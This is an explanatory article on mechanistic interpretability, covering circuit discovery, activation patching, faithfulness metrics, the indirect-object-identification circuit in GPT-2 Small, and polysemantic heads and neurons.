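# Whole-module circuit analysis and polysemantic units: why a component's role depends on context, and the move to finer-grained nodes

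## Modules, circuits and the tests used to find them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In circuit analysis, one of its main methods, a researcher picks a narrow behaviour, such as choosing "is" or "are" after a noun, and looks for the small set of internal parts that produces it. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

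The first circuits found in transformer language models were made up of whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks, together called modules. Many modules turned out to do different jobs on different text. Researchers have since moved towards smaller parts, especially the features that a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, extracts from a model's activations. Judging whether that move solved the problem requires knowing what the standard tests measure, and those tests depend on how a transformer adds up its output.

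### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of numbers, its embedding. A transformer then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The heads and the MLP block each compute an output from the vector at a token's position and add it to that vector.

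Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers on this running total, the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ it is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $\text{Attn}_k$ is the sum of the outputs of all the heads in layer $k$. After the last layer, the model multiplies the total by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

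Nothing overwrites the earlier terms, so the sum that layer 9 takes as input still includes the output of a head in layer 2, and layer 9 can use it directly. A later module can cancel a term by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

The equation omits layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each module takes its input. Researchers usually fold most of it into the neighbouring weights and treat the rest as a scale factor, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey of the field, still does. But the scale factor depends on the whole stream, so the terms are not quite as independent as they appear in the sum.

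### Inside a head and inside an MLP block

An attention head moves information between token positions. Two matrices describe it. The QK (query-key) matrix gives a score to each pair of positions, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. The OV (output-value) matrix turns the stream at a source position into the vector that the head will add at its destination. In short, QK settles where the head attends and OV settles what it copies from there. If $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$, the head adds

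$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$. Once the weights $A_{ij}$ are fixed, this is a linear function of the stream, and for that reason heads were easier to study than MLP blocks.

The split between where a head attends and what it copies also limits what the head can do. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, a single head could raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and what it copies from "keep" favours both "mind" and "bay" in either case. It must therefore also raise the probability of the incorrect phrase "keep … in bay".

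An MLP block computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$ separately at each position, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry of its input. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is a neuron. One row of $W_1$ determines what the neuron responds to in the stream, and one column of $W_2$ is the direction it adds when active, so the block's output is a sum over neurons plus the constant $b_2$. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Some papers use "neuron" more loosely. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any single coordinate of an activation vector, including coordinates of the residual stream, which no nonlinear function acts on individually.

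### From modules to circuits

Every module's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so one can draw the model's computation as a graph. The nodes are the embedding, the modules and the final logits. Each node has an edge to every later node, not just those in the next layer, because its output is a term in their inputs. A head takes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream separately, so detailed graphs give it three edges from each earlier node.

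The number of edges in a model's graph depends heavily on what counts as a node. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph of about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a separate copy of every module at every token position. This gives GPT-2 Small almost 600,000 edges on prompts of about a sentence, and Llama-3-8B more than 25 million.

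A circuit is a small subgraph thought to produce a particular behaviour. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output and drops each edge whose removal changes the result by less than a threshold. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges.

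The best-known circuit is older, and its discoverers found it largely by hand. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. They noted that their definition of a circuit was coarser than one from earlier work on image models, which used features as nodes. A feature in this sense is a direction in activation space that has some meaning of its own.

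Researchers used modules mostly because the architecture already supplies them, so nobody has to train anything extra to find them. There are also far fewer modules than neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 modules in five small open models, compared with 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. A module is also easy to remove, because its output is one term in a sum and a researcher can delete that term and leave the others in place.

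Using whole modules as units also had known drawbacks. In their survey of possible units, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out that a head's output is a vector with many dimensions, so one can't simply read off everything the head does. Removing a module also does more than subtract its output, because later modules respond to the change. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been mostly inactive on this task took over the copying.

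### Ablation, patching and attribution

All the tests for whether a unit belongs in a circuit change the unit's activation and watch a number. Take an example from Marks and colleagues: the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the metric

$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x).$$

Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels, so $m$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", called the logit difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $m$ is −3 on "The teacher", which makes "is" about twenty times as likely as "are", and +2 on "The teachers".

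Ablation is the least precise test. If setting one head's output to zero on "The teacher" raises $m$ from −3 to −1, the head matters, but its role is unclear. It may have carried the information that the noun is singular, or only that a noun has just appeared, which the model needs to predict any verb. Zero is also an arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later modules rely on a head's average output as a constant.

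They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. The choice of reference set determines what information the average removes. If the prompts are "The" plus a noun, half singular and half plural, the average keeps what they share but not whether the noun is singular or plural. For the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the task's own sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is the information needed to solve the task.

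Activation patching is more selective. It uses a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in one respect:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, "The teachers", and store the activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, "The teacher", and note the metric: −3.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the stored value and let everything downstream recompute. Say the metric is now −1.5.
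4. Subtract, then repeat for the next unit.

The result is the unit's indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $a$ is the unit's activation, $a_{\text{patch}}$ is its value on the corrupted prompt, and "do" marks a value that the researcher imposes. In the example the effect is −1.5 − (−3) = 1.5, out of a gap of 5 between the two prompts. (Barez and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the same head would score −1.5 in their notation.)

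Patching results depend on the pair of prompts. Both teacher prompts are in English and mention the same profession. A head that handles the language or the profession has nearly the same output on both, so patching it does almost nothing, even if the model would fail without it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt locates where the model keeps track of the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. They add that a patching result holds only for the distribution of prompts behind it. The size of a head's effect on the teacher pair, whether zero or large, therefore doesn't show what the head does on other prompts.

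The direction of the patch also matters. The steps above put a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising), which tests whether the behaviour depends on the unit. One can also put a clean activation into a corrupted run (denoising), which tests whether the unit is enough to restore the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, units A and B both feed a unit C. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it. If C needs just one of them, noising A alone has no effect because B is still intact, while denoising A alone restores the behaviour. A researcher who patches one unit at a time, in only one direction, can therefore miss both A and B.

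*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference as the metric, partly because it can detect modules that make the right answer less likely.

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every unit. That is fine for a few hundred modules, and hopeless for 350,000 neurons over a thousand prompt pairs. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate from the gradient, which gives the rate at which $m$ changes as each activation changes:

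$$\text{IE} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

with the gradient taken on the clean run. Suppose the head's output has two dimensions, the patch would change them by 0.5 and −1, and the gradient is 2 and −0.5. The estimate is then 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5, which here happens to match the measured effect. Two forward passes and one backward pass give such estimates for every unit in the model at once.

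Attribution patching's estimates can be rough. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for the edges of a small model. The correlation was weak ($R^2$ = 0.27), and the estimates were too large by a factor of about two. The method fails where the gradient is zero. Still, on two of three tasks, ranking edges by these estimates was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that earlier researchers had found, so a roughly correct ranking seems to be enough for that purpose.

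A common refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points on the straight line between the clean and the patched activation, which makes the estimate more accurate when the response is nonlinear. Li and Subramani compared it with a newer method, relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The two methods' module scores correlated only weakly (0.36 on average). Of all the modules in either method's circuit for a task, 23% were in both. The contents of a published circuit therefore depend partly on the choice of estimator.

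### Scoring a whole circuit

Single effects don't show whether a set of units is enough to produce the behaviour. For that, researchers keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and see how much of the performance remains. Marks and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the average metric with every node outside $C$ mean-ablated, $m(M)$ is the metric for the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the metric with every node ablated. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ removes the credit for whatever the averages alone achieve.

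Suppose the intact model scores −3 on "The teacher", as before, and the model with everything ablated scores −0.5, a slight leaning towards "is". If the circuit alone scores −2.5, its faithfulness is (−2.5 + 0.5) / (−3 + 0.5) = 0.8.

Values can exceed 1. For example, a circuit that leaves out heads pushing towards "are" might score −3.5, which gives 1.2. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that whether this is good depends on the aim. A higher value is better if the aim is to find the parts that help performance, but if the aim is to reproduce what the model does, including its errors, 1.2 is as far off as 0.8.

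A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still omit half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. Each alone is perfectly faithful, but an account that names only one is wrong about how the model works. Completeness is meant to detect such omissions. Marks and colleagues measure it by computing the same ratio for the circuit's complement, which is everything in the model except the circuit. If the complement scores −1.25 on "The teacher", the ratio is (−1.25 + 0.5) / (−3 + 0.5) = 0.3. The ideal is 0, so a low ratio means a complete circuit. The faithfulness and completeness ratios need not add up to 1; for the two identical circuits, both are 1.

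Wang and colleagues use the same word for a stricter test. They remove the same set of nodes from the circuit and from the full model, and require the two to perform similarly for every such set. (The complement ratio covers one case of this test, where the whole circuit is removed from both.) Their 26-head circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference and passed when the removed nodes were random or formed a natural group. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit's logit difference and the model's. The intact model's logit difference is 3.56.

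## What it means to say that a module has a role

Faithfulness and completeness are scores for a set of heads, and they don't depend on the roles assigned to those heads. The claim that a head has a particular role, such as "copies the name it attends to", therefore needs separate evidence. Wang and colleagues gathered a good deal of it for the Mary and John task. They sorted the 26 heads of their circuit into seven classes, named each class after a role, and ran further experiments to support the names.

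### Seven classes of heads

Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification (IOI). Take the sentence "After John and Mary went to the store ...". John is the subject of the second clause and Mary is the indirect object, so the next word should be "Mary". A simple rule gives this answer: list the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. On their account GPT-2 Small does roughly this, in four steps:

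1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and add a vector that marks where it was.
2. Four induction heads reach the same result by a longer route. Two previous-token heads have already copied information about the first "John" onto the token after it, "and". The induction heads, also active at the second "John", attend to that "and".
3. At the last token, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John". What they copy from there changes the queries of later heads, which then attend less to "John".
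4. Three name movers, also active at "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit of the name they attend to.

The other ten heads don't fit the rule as neatly. Two negative name movers attend to names and lower their logits. Wang and colleagues thought this might hedge against confident mistakes, though later work on other text suggests a more general role. Eight backup name movers contribute little until researchers ablate the regular ones.

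### The experiments behind two of the labels

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later module, so it can't show whether the head acts on the logits directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, replaced one head's output at "to" with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names, and computed the logits with every other head's output held at its original value. Only a few heads had a large direct effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) cut the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

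This establishes that three heads push directly towards the right name, but not that they copy it. To test whether they do, Wang and colleagues measured the heads' attention and found that, on average, the three put 0.59 of it on the indirect object. The more attention a head gave to a name, the further its output pointed in the direction of that name's logit (correlation above 0.81).

They also computed a copy score from the weights. They took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP block, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and then by the matrix that produces logits, and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. This simulates a head that attends only to the name. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

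Head 9.9's OV matrix is the same on every prompt, so it should promote a name it attends to fairly reliably in other sentences too. The finding that it attends to the indirect object covers only IOI sentences. The evidence for copying is also limited in one respect, because a test that uses only names can't distinguish a head that copies names from one that copies anything. When Wang and colleagues ran the model on random tokens repeated in the same order, most of the regular and backup name movers pushed towards the correct next token, so "name mover" is probably too narrow a label.

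The S-inhibition heads were found by patching the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. Four heads had a large effect: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When all four were patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", which gave the heads their name.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads pass on the identity of the repeated name or the position of its first occurrence. They replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences and measured the logit difference, here Mary's logit minus John's, averaged over many sentences of this type.

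| Names in the sentence that supplied the outputs | What has changed about the repeated name | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | nothing | 3.55 |
| Mary and John … Mary | which name it is | 1.77 |
| Mary and John … John | where it first occurs | −0.99 |
| John and Mary … Mary | both | −3.16 |

In the third row the heads still carry the right name, but the wrong place, and the model now prefers "John". Two terms describe these results and those with random names quite well:

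$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position information and −1 for the inverted kind, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, a random or the swapped name. The mean error is 7% of the baseline. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself.

The labels further upstream have weaker support. Wang and colleagues listed checks on the weights of the duplicate-token and induction heads that they had no time to run. Later heads in the IOI circuit also unexpectedly use the output of the induction heads as a pointer to the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not work out how. In earlier work, induction heads were known for continuing repeated sequences. After "A B … A", they raise the logit of B, which in the example would mean predicting "and" after the second "John".

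### What the scores for the whole circuit add

Besides faithfulness and completeness, Wang and colleagues used a third criterion, minimality, to check for unnecessary heads. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads to remove so that the head made a clear difference to the remaining circuit. With the other three induction heads removed, for instance, head 5.5 raised the circuit's logit difference from 0.97 to 2.12. Every head passed, though some only narrowly. In the best case they found for backup head 9.0, it raised the logit difference from 0.41 to 0.45.

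Faithfulness was a poor guide to the right set of heads. A naive circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. The full circuit did better only on the milder completeness tests. In the worst-case search, both did about equally badly, and the sets of heads that exposed the gaps mixed several classes in ways nobody could interpret.

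Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and that they left the MLP blocks out of the analysis, although ablating every block after the first makes the model prefer the wrong name.

### Five choices behind every label

All the patching experiments above measure an effect that depends on more than the head. One can write it as

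$$E_u(D, c, m, t, s) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,m(x \mid \text{do}(a_{u,t} = a_{u,t}(c(x))),\, s) - m(x \mid s)\,\big]$$

Here $u$ is the head and $a_{u,t}$ is its output at token position $t$. $D$ is the distribution of prompts, $c$ turns each prompt into its contrast prompt, $m$ is the metric, and $s$ is the state of the other heads (intact, ablated or frozen). For mean ablation, an average over contrast prompts replaces $a_{u,t}(c(x))$.

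The claim "Head 9.9 moves names on these prompts" covers one setting of the five arguments, while "Head 9.9 moves names" covers every setting, or at least every $D$ the model is likely to be used on. An experiment at one setting can't support the broader claim unless something else, such as the copy score, gives reason to think the result carries over to the others.

The table above shows how much the choice of contrast prompt can change the result. A researcher who patched the S-inhibition heads only from "Mary and John … Mary" would conclude that they pass on the repeated name, and would miss the larger effect of position, because position is the same in both sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda list several such contrasts for IOI and the property each one traces. The choice of contrast can even reverse a head's apparent role. Head 0.10 is a duplicate-token head and, by Wang and colleagues'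 evidence, helps with the task. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared contrasts that swap one name for another with contrasts that add random noise to the name's embedding. With noise, 0.10 appeared to hurt performance. The noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention to the first "John", so the experiment was measuring a head that no longer worked normally.

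In the same comparison, the choice of metric affected which heads were found. With swapped names, measuring the probability of the right answer revealed only one of the two negative name movers, while measuring the logit difference revealed both.

GPT-2 Small picks the wrong name on just under 1% of IOI prompts, too few to affect an average much. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often the circuit picks the same name as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit's 26 heads matched more than 99% of the model's correct choices but only about 15% of its errors. On the other errors, the circuit picked the right name, so it did the task better than the full model.

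Zhang and colleagues then added back 63 head-position combinations that the circuit leaves out. On new prompts, this raised agreement on errors from 14% to 75% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. They traced many of the 137 newly matched errors to the object in the sentence. In "gave a bone to", for example, information from "bone" altered what the S-inhibition heads passed on, and the name movers then copied the subject. Replacing that information with the equivalent from "gave a snack to" restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. Including mistakes in the metric therefore adds heads to the circuit. It also changes the description of the heads already there, since S-inhibition depends on the object as well as on the repeated name.

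A head's label rarely mentions token position, so position is easy to overlook. The nodes in Wang and colleagues' circuit are pairs of a head and a position, and the circuit contains 1.1% of all such pairs. It includes head 9.9 at "to" but does not specify what 9.9 does at "store", where the head also runs and adds a vector to the residual stream.

A head's role also depends on $s$, the state of the other heads. The eight backup name movers take over when a researcher ablates the name movers. Before the ablation, four of them behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two follow the subject, so "backup name mover" describes what they do after the ablation. For head 10.7, changing $s$ reverses the sign of its effect on the same prompts. It is a negative name mover in the intact model, but after the ablation it pushes slightly towards the right name.

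*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains part of this. When the name movers have promoted a name, the backup heads attend to it less and the negative heads attend to it more. Ablating the name movers reverses both effects, and the two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause of this compensation was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout. Compensation also occurs outside the IOI task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for single heads of Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of ordinary training text, and found partial compensation for many heads in the later layers. Ablating a head in an otherwise intact model will therefore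 often understate what the head normally contributes.

### Changing the prompts

The remaining argument is $D$, the distribution of prompts. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates in two name orders, BABA ("John and Mary … John") and ABBA ("Mary and John … John"), where B is the subject and A the answer. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) ran GPT-2 Small on all nine million prompts that the BABA templates can produce from the original word lists. The model does not do the task at all for some names, such as Lisa, which the average over random names had hidden.

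*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt by finding the low-dimensional signals that cause each head to attend where it does. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clean groups, one for each name order. Head 9.9 moves the right name in both groups, but the signals that direct its attention differ markedly. In BABA sentences the answer is the second name, and four earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". That signal would pick the wrong name in ABBA sentences, where the circuit relies on more general signals about parallel structure. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions are only suggestive, but the split between the groups doesn't depend on them.

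So 9.9 has one role at its output but two mechanisms at its input, and a single circuit averaged over both orders mixes the two mechanisms. The task divides differently in other models. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by template wording. In a multilingual model, they grouped first by template and then by language, and they used the same modules but partly different signals.

### Changing the ablation

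In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested Wang and colleagues' circuit in several ways. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. When whole heads were ablated, replacing their activations with values from a single contrast prompt gave lower scores than using averages over many. Ablating at every position, rather than only those the circuit specifies, also lowered the scores. BABA sentences scored higher than ABBA sentences. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gave a higher figure than Wang and colleagues' method of dividing one average by the other.

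The test closest to the circuit as described, with edges at specific positions, gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that if Wang and colleagues had seen such a score, they might have trusted their circuit less and chosen different edges. Scores also varied widely between prompts. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero on those prompts. A circuit that is wrong on individual prompts can still match the model on average, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

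Zhang and colleagues' newer figures for the same 26 heads show a similar spread: a faithfulness of 0.956 with averages, 0.644 with values from a single contrast prompt, and 0.906 with constants trained to keep the output close to the model's. (They subtract the score of an empty circuit, which Wang and colleagues did not, so the first figure isn't directly comparable with the original 87%.)

Different ablations can produce different circuits for the same model without either circuit being wrong. Miller and colleagues tested this on tiny transformers whose true mechanism was known, because a compiler had written their weights from a program. One of these models outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One particular edge into its attention head supplies only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every input, so swapping in activations from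 another input changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Setting the edge to zero destroys the positions, so the edge has to stay. Which circuit is right depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task, and Miller and colleagues therefore conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

These results cast more doubt on the scores than on the labels. The name movers' copy scores are computed from the weights, so the choice of ablation doesn't affect them. The S-inhibition label is more open to doubt because the evidence for it comes almost entirely from patching.

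### The case for a narrow explanation

Wang and colleagues did not claim to explain all of GPT-2 Small. They compared their work to the study of model organisms in biology, where studying one species closely reveals phenomena that are common in others. Researchers first noticed backup heads, for example, on this artificial task, and later found similar compensation in other models and on ordinary text.

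A narrow explanation can also yield predictions. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two halves of the usual prompt. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers conceded that someone could find such examples without knowing the circuit. The circuit also explains only part of the failure, because it does not account for the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary".

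Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the ablation to fit the question and reporting the choice, rather than relying on one universal test. Mean ablation suits the question of how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names, given that it is about to output a name. Zero ablation suits a broader question, which includes how the model comes to output a name at all.

This defence works as long as the claim includes its conditions, but a label like "name mover" omits all five. The full claim would be roughly that, on sentences from 15 templates, at the last token and with the other heads intact, head 9.9 attends mostly to the indirect object and raises that name's logit, as measured against sentences with three different names. The evidence for that claim is good, but we can infer very little from it about what 9.9 does in a recipe or a Python file.

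## Heads and neurons that do different things in different contexts

To find out what a unit does outside one task, researchers run the model on a broad sample of text and look at where the unit is most active. Many of the heads and neurons they examined this way were polysemantic.

A neuron is polysemantic if it is strongly active on several unrelated kinds of input. For a head, the term describes what the head does. A head is polysemantic if it has a large patching effect $E_u$ on at least two prompt distributions and no single description of where it attends and what it copies fits both. Head 9.9 affects the logits in both name orders of the IOI task, but this counts as one role because it moves the right name each time.

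Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends largely on which inputs we consider "unrelated". Suppose a unit is active on descriptions of hot objects and of two gases mixing. Someone who knows no thermodynamics would call it polysemantic, but a physicist might recognise entropy in both.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers sometimes use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, but polysemanticity is an observed phenomenon and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. Barez and colleagues therefore list polysemanticity under basic concepts and superposition under hypotheses. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

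Take a layer with only two neurons that represents three features as the directions

$$A = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad B = \left(\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad C = (-1, 0).$$

The first neuron is positive for both A and B, so it is polysemantic, and no rotation of the axes can give each of the three features its own axis. Because the features overlap, measuring along A when only B is present gives $A \cdot B = -\tfrac12$ instead of 0. A threshold at zero removes that error, but when A and B occur together, the measurement for A is ½ instead of 1. Superposition therefore causes little error only for features that rarely occur together. Larger layers can represent far more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

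A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons represent just two features, as $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, the first neuron responds equally to both. These directions are perpendicular, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts each feature on its own axis.

Some computations mix their inputs for good reason. A network can multiply two numbers by using

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

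with some neurons that depend on $x + y$ and others that depend on $x - y$. A researcher who varied $x$ and $y$ one at a time would find neurons that respond to both, although there are only two quantities to represent. Two other possibilities are more speculative. A network might encode some information in a form other than directions, or it might memorise facts in a dense code in which every neuron contributes to many of them.

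Heads have another way of doing several jobs without superposition. In *HeadVis*, which describes an Anthropic tool for inspecting attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out that a head's output has many dimensions. One head can therefore write the results of unrelated jobs in different directions, and later modules can tell them apart from that head alone. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later modules need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. Luger and colleagues call this superposition by definition. Their definition is looser than the one above because it also covers the two perpendicular features in the example, which take two neurons to tell apart even though there are no more features than dimensions.

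If a rotation separates the features, a researcher only needs to choose better axes, but under superposition, a researcher needs more directions than there are axes. Sparse autoencoders address this second case.

A function can also be spread over several heads. This is the converse of polysemanticity, in which one unit has several functions. The same head can be polysemantic and share a function with other heads. The two cases can look alike to a researcher who inspects heads one at a time, because either can produce a head whose attention makes no sense on its own.

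### Neurons whose meaning changes with the dataset

Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading this can be. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, puts a marker token in front of each sentence, and researchers often use the final-layer vector at that token to represent the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues called each of the vector's 768 coordinates a neuron. They computed the vector for 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

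The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed between datasets. Those from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from the question-answering passages began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have found an interpretation that seemed convincing.

To see how common this was, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, compared with 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. But both annotators also found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets from random directions in the space, so individual neurons were no more meaningful than any other direction.

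Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect mainly to the geometry of the space. The four datasets lie in different regions, and a simple linear classifier could separate them with high accuracy. Sentences that lie close together tend to be alike. So in almost any direction, the most extreme sentences from a given dataset are near each other and have something in common, but where they lie and what they share differ between datasets.

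They distinguished three ways in which such a space can represent a concept. A concept has a global direction if moving in that direction from any starting point makes the concept more frequent. A dataset-level direction has this effect only in the region where one dataset lies. A local concept is a cluster, with no direction along which it becomes more frequent. To look for directions, they sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, it did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs passed in all four datasets. This is far more than chance would produce, so BERT has some global directions, but most of the trends held in only some of the datasets.

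These results are better evidence against reading top examples than for polysemantic neurons, because the coordinates are not MLP neurons and the experiments did not test whether BERT uses any of them. MLP neurons are hard to summarise too. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, only 5,203 of the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. An explanation can account for little of the variation because the neuron has several meanings, or because it has none that fits into a short description.

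### A head with two jobs in one prompt

Heads are easier to test, because researchers can see where they attend. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) studied a small model with four layers of heads and no MLP blocks, trained partly on Python code. A docstring is the comment that describes what a function does. If a function has the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and the docstring already has lines for `load` and `size`, the model should name `files` after the next `:param`. It did so about 75% of the time.

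The model could get this right by counting lines, or by ruling out names it had already used. Heimersheim and Janiak blocked both shortcuts by adding random arguments to the definition, and the model was still right 56% of the time (chance was 17%). What remains is to take the latest argument in the docstring, `size`, find it in the definition and copy the argument that comes after it. Patching with altered argument names showed head 1.4 taking part at two places in the prompt:

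- At the comma after `size` in the definition, it attends to `size`. It behaves there like a previous-token head, though a fuzzy one, since it also attends to other nearby tokens.
- At the last `param` in the docstring, it attends to `size` again, but to the copy in the docstring, which came right after the previous `param`. This is what an induction head does.

To test whether a single rule could have produced both patterns, Heimersheim and Janiak used short prompts of the form S A B C S, where S is the token they varied and A, B and C are different words. From the second S, an induction head should attend to A and a previous-token head to C. When S was `param`, head 1.4 attended to A. When S was a comma, it attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. For most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the token that marks the start of the text, which usually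 means a head is inactive.

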